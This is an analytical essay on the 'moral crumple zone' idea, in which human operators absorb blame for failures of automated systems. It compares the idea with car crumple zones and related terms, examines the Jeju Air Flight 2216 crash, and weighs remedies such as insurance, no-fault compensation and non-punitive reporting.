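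Porter and colleagues' last test, about conflicting duties, may be the hardest for a company to meet. If the manager who is meant to switch off an AI system also has a target for how many staff use AI each week, that manager has a reason to leave it running. Separating the two jobs would help, as would a rule that stopping an agent in good faith is never held against anyone.

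## Where the comparison with a crumple zone holds and where it fails

A manager who is held responsible for an AI system but has no power to stop it is in much the same position Elish described. How closely that position resembles a car's crumple zone depends on which features we compare.

| | Crumple zone in a car | Moral crumple zone |
|---|---|---|
| What it absorbs | Kinetic energy | Blame, and sometimes punishment |
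| What it protects | The people in the car | The reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it |
| Who designed it | Engineers | Often nobody |
| What happens to the load | Most of it turns into heat | Several parties may each bear it in full |
| Testing | Crash tests before the car goes on sale | Hardly any before an accident |
| Replacement | A garage fits new parts | The employer hires someone else, but the operator may never recover |

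### What the two zones have in common

In a frontal crash, the bumper and crash boxes fold first because they are nearest the obstacle. An operator is similarly nearest to the harm, because the last action or failure to act before it is usually theirs. The operator is also the easiest person to identify. Police in Tempe knew on the night of the crash who had been behind the wheel, but the NTSB took twenty months to complete its account of why Uber's software had not braked.

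The structure behind a car's crumple zone keeps its shape in a crash. Similarly, an employer may dismiss an operator and carry on with the same equipment and rules. This part of the comparison is less reliable, because blame often reaches others besides the operator. Uber's self-driving programme, for example, never fully recovered from the Tempe crash.

A car's front end can absorb only so much energy before it is fully crushed, and an operator can bear only so much of the consequences of an accident. A safety driver can lose a job or go to prison but can't pay $129 million in damages, and a dead pilot can't stand trial. Injured people and prosecutors then have to turn to the airline or the manufacturer. This may help explain why Vasquez was criminally convicted after the Tempe crash while Uber paid the settlement.

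Both arrangements are also hard to see until something goes wrong. A car buyer can't tell where the rails will fold, and a job monitoring a reliable machine looks comfortable on most days. But an engineer can read the car's drawings, and a lawyer can read the documents that make an operator responsible, such as the rule that gives a pilot final authority or the terms of service for a coding agent.

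An employer could go further and run something like a crash test by describing a plausible failure to mock jurors, asking whom they would blame, and comparing their answers with an engineer's account of who could have prevented it. If the jurors mostly blamed someone who could have done little, the employer could change the job before anyone got hurt. The results would predict real reactions only roughly, but the test would cost far less than crashing a car.

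A crumple zone reduces the force on the occupants by making the stop last longer, whereas blaming the operator early tends to end an inquiry quickly. Waiting for the investigators' report before judging the operator would be closer to how a crumple zone works.

### Whom the zone protects, and who designed it

Elish points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. A critic could say that this ruins the comparison, since the purpose of a crumple zone is to protect people.

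A car's crumple zone and a moral crumple zone both sacrifice something less valued to protect something more valued. Nobody objects to this in a car, because steel has no interests. But it is wrong to value a product's reputation above the person sacrificed to protect it, and Elish's term is useful mainly because it makes this difference easy to see. The term may also confuse readers who know that crumple zones save lives, since they could take a moral crumple zone for a safety feature.

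Hohenstein and Jung's messaging experiment is closer to a physical crumple zone in this respect, because an AI took the blame and protected a human relationship.

The word "zone" also suggests that someone designed it. Calling an operator a crumple zone may therefore seem to accuse the manufacturer of planning to sacrifice the operator. Elish's 2019 definition doesn't require such a plan, and her cases contain little evidence of one.

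Cars from before the 1950s are a better comparison for moral crumple zones that arise by accident, because those cars crumpled wherever they were weakest, which was sometimes the cabin. Like the older carmakers, an organisation that has never considered who will answer for a failure may well have a crumple zone it didn't design. If it leaves that zone in place after someone has pointed it out, it does so by choice.

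For the employer, replacing an operator after an accident is rather like replacing a crushed crash box, and the repaired system has the same weakness as before. But replacement does not undo the harm to the old operator, who may have a criminal record or no career.

### Why blame does not behave like energy

If a car hits a wall with 145 kJ of kinetic energy and its front end absorbs 100 kJ, something else must absorb the other 45 kJ. Blame, unlike energy, has no fixed total. Suppose a pharmacist dispenses ten times the right dose and a nurse gives it without reading the label. Either could have saved the patient with a simple check. Each is fully to blame, and the nurse's carelessness doesn't make the pharmacist less to blame.

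Porter and colleagues treat causation similarly. In their framework, someone can be causally responsible without being the only or most important cause. They suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The wrong dose and the unread label both pass, so the test avoids arguments about which was *the* cause. But even the patient's being in hospital passes, so deciding who deserves blame takes further argument about what each person knew and could have done.

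If blame has no fixed total, blaming either the operator or the company doesn't by itself clear the other. Some of the experiments fit this view. When a hospital's AI system was badly designed, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more but didn't blame the nurse any less.

Some consequences of blame, however, have a fixed total. Compensation does, since the jury in the Tesla case had to divide 100% of the fault. Attention roughly does too, because a front page has room for one main headline and an investigator has limited time. Elish's newspaper evidence is mostly about attention. The comparison with absorbed energy works fairly well for compensation and attention but badly for blame itself, and writers who use the term seldom distinguish between them.

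The total bill for an accident is fixed, so any share that others pay reduces the manufacturer's share and its incentive to prevent accidents. A car's crumple zone doesn't create this problem. Suppose a manufacturer could redesign a product for $6 million and prevent accidents that would otherwise cause $20 million of harm. If it has to pay for all the harm, the redesign saves it $14 million. If operators, their employers and their insurers end up paying four-fifths, the manufacturer expects to pay only $4 million, so it is cheaper to leave the product alone. Society is then $14 million worse off. Regulators and fear of bad publicity also push manufacturers to fix products, but that fear is weaker when an operator takes the blame.

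Protection may also make drivers a little less careful. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars took more risks and that this harmed pedestrians. Most later studies have found a smaller effect. Drivers still have good reasons to avoid a crash, whereas a manufacturer that is shielded from the consequences of an accident may lose very little.

### Small cars and heavy trucks

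Crash compatibility may be a closer match. When a heavy truck hits a small car, the car's front gives way first because designers made the truck's front stiff enough to protect its own occupants in a crash into a wall. That stiffness harms people in smaller cars, although the designers did not intend to use other cars as a crumple zone.

A company usually has lawyers, press officers and the software's records, while an operator may have only a memory of a few confusing seconds. If each side defends itself, the operator is likely to give way first. This comparison doesn't require anyone to intend that result, and it puts a person on the losing side, so it avoids both main faults in the crumple zone comparison.

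The comparison also suggests better remedies. Engineers protected people in small cars by strengthening the cabins and by getting truck makers to line up their front structures with those of cars. The equivalents for an operator would be independent legal advice, a union, and a right to see the system's records. The technician and physicist who could reproduce the Therac-25's fault at will had something like this protection.

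The comparison is still imperfect. Two colliding vehicles exert equal force on each other, but a company and its employee may not. A truck also meets a car by chance, whereas the company created the operator's job and decided how much control came with it. The comparison also leaves out the people injured in the accident.

### Does the term assume what it should prove?

Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone includes misattribution, so anyone who calls Vasquez one is already claiming that people blamed her too much, and can't use the label as evidence for that claim. A writer who applies the term just because an operator got the blame still needs to argue that the blame was excessive.

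One of Elish's smaller examples is open to this objection. Between 2015 and 2017 Google published accident records for its self-driving test cars and attributed nearly all the accidents to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more slowly or cautiously than the drivers behind them expected. In that case, she argues, control was shared and the human drivers became the moral crumple zone.

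This is a reasonable guess, but she offers it only as a possibility, and a driver who runs into the car in front has usually been following too closely. To support the claim, a researcher would need to show that Google's cars were hit from behind more often per mile than ordinary cars on the same streets, or that Google's cars braked where a person would not have. The drivers behind were also not operating Google's system, so the example fits the definition only loosely.

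A defender could reply that many useful terms have a judgement built into them. Nobody thinks "wrongful conviction" begs the question, because appeal courts have procedures for deciding when it applies. The moral crumple zone has no such procedure. The cheese-factory study came closest to supplying one, since Douer and colleagues worked out the operator's best available action before asking managers whom they would blame.

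Another reply is that Elish claims less than her critics suppose. She writes that responsibility "may be misattributed", and she calls the concept a provocation to rethink how people assign responsibility. Because a provocation needs no proof, this reply defends her article better than it defends later writers who treat the concept as a finding.

The most practical answer to this objection is to assess the two parts of the claim separately. One group of researchers would record how much blame each party received, and another, without seeing those results, would judge what each party knew and could have done. Only a clear mismatch between the two sets of findings would count as a moral crumple zone. The objection would then apply to careless uses of the term, which are common, but not to the concept itself.

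### Philosophers who doubt the responsibility gap

A related dispute concerns responsibility gaps, where harm occurs but no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would create such gaps because nobody can fully predict or control what they do. Elish describes operators as filling gaps in accountability, so her account might seem to depend on responsibility gaps existing.

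In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates gaps in responsibility. He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as judging their character, demanding reasons from them and imposing sanctions. If one of these makes no sense in a particular case, others still might. For example, people can ask a developer to explain a product's behaviour even if the developer did not foresee it.

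Peter Königs is more cautious. In a 2022 article, he asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they matter. Some harms, such as lightning striking a house, are nobody's fault, and people live with that. If the worry is that companies will become careless, the law can make them pay without finding anyone blameworthy.

Neither argument does much to weaken Elish's. People can blame the wrong person whether or not there is a responsibility gap, and at Three Mile Island there were managers and regulators to blame as well as operators. Königs's argument may even support hers. Operators are most likely to be wrongly blamed when everyone feels that somebody must be at fault, and accepting that sometimes nobody is would relieve some of that pressure. The risk is that companies will claim a responsibility gap whenever their own conduct is questioned.

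### Scapegoats, fuses, sponges and sinks

Several other terms compete with Elish's.

| Term | Who or what takes the blame or damage | Does someone have to intend it? | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoat | A chosen person, who may have had nothing to do with the harm | Usually | The people who chose them |
| Fuse | A cheap part made to fail first | Yes | The rest of the circuit |
| Liability sponge or sink | The human nearest the harm | No | Others who might be liable |
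| Accountability sink | Nobody in particular | No | The people who made the rules |
| Moral crumple zone | The operator | No | The technology's reputation |

The original scapegoat, in the Book of Leviticus, was a blameless goat that carried the people's sins into the wilderness. Operators have usually played some part in what went wrong, often an important one, so calling them scapegoats overstates most operators' innocence. The word also suggests a deliberate choice of whom to blame.

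A fuse matches one part of Elish's idea better than a crumple zone does, because it mainly protects equipment rather than people. Its thin wire melts when the current gets too high, which saves the wiring and whatever is connected to it. But a blown fuse also cuts off the current and stops the machine, whereas dismissing an operator seldom stops the automated system. Dismissal is more like repeatedly replacing a blown fuse without looking for the short circuit.

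The term "liability sponge" describes who ends up with the liability and leaves open whether they deserve it, so it is less open than the other terms to the objection that it assumes its conclusion. Elish uses it for operators' tendency to absorb liability, and reserves "moral crumple zone" for the way a system's structure and the media take advantage of this tendency.

The British writer Dan Davies introduced the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement, such as a fixed policy, that turns a decision into the output of a procedure, so that nobody seems to have made it. In one of his examples, the airline KLM had 440 ground squirrels killed in a shredder at Schiphol airport in 1999 because they had arrived without the right papers. People were appalled, but the airline's staff had followed government instructions, and it was hard to say who was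 responsible.

An accountability sink differs from a moral crumple zone in that it leaves no one to blame, rather than putting the blame on the wrong person. The two can occur together, as when bank staff interviewed by Lee and colleagues took customers' anger over loan decisions that no identifiable person had made. Davies also holds that people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it. This is close to Elish's view of what is fair, but the people in her cases were held accountable for more than they could change.

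### Jeju Air Flight 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 from Bangkok flew into a flock of ducks as it approached Muan airport in South Korea. The pilots broke off the landing and turned to land in the opposite direction. They touched down with the landing gear up, about 1,200 m along a 2,500 m runway. The aircraft slid off the far end and hit a mound of earth and concrete that supported the localizer, an array of antennas that guides aircraft towards the centreline. Of the 181 people aboard, 179 died. The two survivors were flight attendants seated at the far rear.

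The argument since then has been about the mound and the pilots. Investigators found that birds had struck both engines. According to Reuters' *Jeju Air crash victims could have all survived without concrete barrier* (2026), an update the investigators prepared in July 2025 added that the pilots had shut off the less-damaged engine. The investigators did not release the update publicly because the victims' families objected. The pilots' union also objected, and both groups accused the investigators of neglecting other causes. Both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash, so they did not record most of what the pilots did after the bird strike.

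The investigation board also commissioned a computer simulation from a South Korean engineering institute. Kim Eun-hye, an opposition member of parliament, disclosed the results in January 2026. In the simulation, the landing itself was too gentle to cause severe injuries, and without the mound the aircraft would have slid about 770 m and stopped. With a breakable support in place of the mound, the aircraft would probably have broken through the perimeter fence without an impact hard enough to cause serious injuries, according to the simulation report quoted in AFP's *S. Korea plane crash victims would have lived but for runway barrier*.

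The 770 m must begin near the end of the runway, because the aircraft had already slid about 1,500 m when it reached the mound. If it was still moving at 65 m/s (234 km/h), stopping over 770 m would take a mean deceleration of about 0.28 g, which passengers in lap belts could easily withstand. If the mound stopped the main part of the aircraft from that speed within 10 m, the mean deceleration was over 21 g, and the speed change was nearly five times the minimum in the forward test for airliner seats.

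The simulation is strong evidence that the mound made the crash far deadlier, but weaker evidence that everyone would have lived without it. Reuters reports that all on board "might" have survived, while AFP reports that they would have. Kim's office declined to share the full report, so outsiders can't check what it assumed about the ground beyond the fence or the risk of fire. One aviation journalist argued soon after the crash that the aircraft would have hit something else anyway, though he had no simulation to support this.

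The government has since conceded that the mound broke the rules. The land ministry told parliament that the support had to be breakable if it stood within 240 m of the end of the runway, as Nelson reported in *South Korea admits concrete mound in Jeju Air crash was unsafe* (2026). The international standard measures the 240 m from the end of the runway strip, a cleared area that continues for 60 m beyond the runway. Most accounts put the mound about 250 m from the end of the runway, so it was about 190 m from the end of the strip, inside the zone where supports had to be breakable.

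Much of the dispute comes from treating De Haven's two questions, why the aircraft came down and why the people in it died, as one. The engine shutdown may help explain why the aircraft came down, and the mound may help explain the deaths. If the simulation is right, the same landing at an airport with a breakable antenna support would have wrecked the aircraft but killed few people or none. But the mound had stood there for years without killing anyone. Under the NESS test, the birds, the overrun and the mound would all count as causes of the deaths, and so would the shutdown if the aircraft could otherwise have landed normally.

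The pilots' share of the blame is harder to determine. Shutting down the wrong engine is a serious mistake, but they had just lost power at low altitude and had very little time. Investigators still have to explain what the cockpit instruments showed and why the landing gear was up. Whatever they find, pilots can't be expected to plan for a concrete structure where the rules require one that breaks on impact.

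The officials who defended the mound had more time to think. On 30 and 31 December 2024, the transport ministry told reporters that the localizer met the relevant rules. In August 2026, police referred seven ministry officials to prosecutors on suspicion of falsifying official documents, an offence that carries up to seven years in prison. *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치* (임, 2026) describes the police's case that the ministry had reviewed the rules, including those on breakable structures, but quoted only the ones that made the mound look acceptable. According to police, someone at a meeting had warned that the mound might not comply and urged caution about the statement.

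The police concluded that the ministry had organised a cover-up, but they found no message or recording in which anyone ordered the awkward rules to be left out, and no sign that the minister or vice-minister was involved. No court has yet tested the case.

If the police are right, this is better evidence of deliberate protection than anything in Elish's cases, because within two days of the crash officials defended a structure they knew to be unsafe. But their statements defended the mound without accusing the pilots. The pilots' colleagues and the bereaved families then resisted the finding about the engine, and much of the public anger was directed at the government. The case also involved no automated system whose failure was blamed on the pilots. It fits the broader pattern of an organisation protecting its equipment's reputation, but the people nearest the crash did not become a moral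 crumple zone.

The official inquiry is unfinished. By late August 2026, investigators had announced no formal cause and prosecutors had charged nobody, the Associated Press reported in *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (95.5 WSB, 2026). Police were still investigating nearly 70 other people, including some who had installed the localizer or run the airport. The investigation board now answers to the prime minister's office instead of the transport ministry, which had been responsible for the airport's safety. Its new chair, the aerospace engineer Choi Ki-young, promised a swift and independent inquiry when he took over in July (정, 2026, *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*).

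Within a month of the crash, without waiting for a verdict, the government said it would remove the barrier at Muan and promised changes at other airports with similar structures, DW reported. State auditors later found concrete localizer supports at five air force bases too, according to 서울신문's *공군 활주로에도 ‘콘크리트 둔덕’ 있었다* (2026). In November 2026 the transport ministry announced a unit dedicated to airport safety, which 이데일리's *국토부, 공항안전 전담조직 신설…12·29 여객기 참사 후속조치* (2026) describes as a response to the crash. An inquiry into the pilots alone would have had no reason to check the other airfields.

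### What would protect an operator

A protective equivalent of the crumple zone would absorb the consequences of a failure without ruining the operator or leaving injured people uncompensated. Insurance is the most familiar candidate. If 10,000 operators each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $5 million loss, they can expect one such loss a year between them. Each can insure against it for $500 a year plus the insurer's costs. Insurance spreads a loss over many people much as a seat belt spreads a force over the pelvis and ribs. But it can't keep an operator out of prison or restore a reputation, and it may make the insured less careful unless the insurer charges more for risky behaviour.

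No-fault compensation pays injured people without first finding a culprit. Since 1974 New Zealand has paid for treatment and lost earnings after accidents, whoever caused them, and in return injured people mostly can't sue for damages. They get help sooner and have no reason to prove that an operator was careless, though prosecutors can still bring criminal charges.

The drawback of replacing lawsuits with a no-fault scheme is that lawsuits also uncover facts, such as the car's data in the Florida case against Tesla. The scheme would need investigators with the power to demand such records, and it should charge companies according to the harm their products cause. Otherwise it would shield manufacturers, just as an operator who takes the blame does.

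Enterprise liability puts the cost on the organisation that runs an activity, whichever employee made the mistake. The Montreal Convention of 1999 already applies a version of this to international air travel. An airline must pay for proven losses from a passenger's death in an accident on board, whether or not it was negligent. At the time of the Jeju Air crash, this applied up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit defined by the International Monetary Fund), or about $200,000 per passenger. Above that amount, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault.

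The families of the 175 passengers could therefore claim this money without settling the dispute about the engine and the mound. The airline can pay first and then try to recover some of the money from whoever was responsible for the mound. This puts most of the financial pressure on organisations that can change training, equipment and airports, rather than on individual pilots.

Compensation has not ended the dispute, though. In late October 2026, nearly two years after the crash, the families announced a campaign for the truth and the punishment of those responsible, according to 이데일리's *제주항공 참사 재수색 마무리…김포공항 보관 잔해서도 유해 추정물 발견* (2026). They had earlier asked the police to disclose their progress in investigating possible aircraft defects, the airline's maintenance and the pilots' mistakes. A compensation scheme can absorb a financial loss, but it does not satisfy people who want an explanation.

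Non-punitive reporting works before an accident. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. NASA runs the scheme because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could take away their licences. If the FAA finds out about an inadvertent violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days.

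The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so it doesn't help an operator after an accident. It is useful for revealing weaknesses while their consequences are still small, but only if someone with the power to fix them acts on the reports in time. Air France crews had reported icing before Flight 447, but their reports did not prevent the crash.
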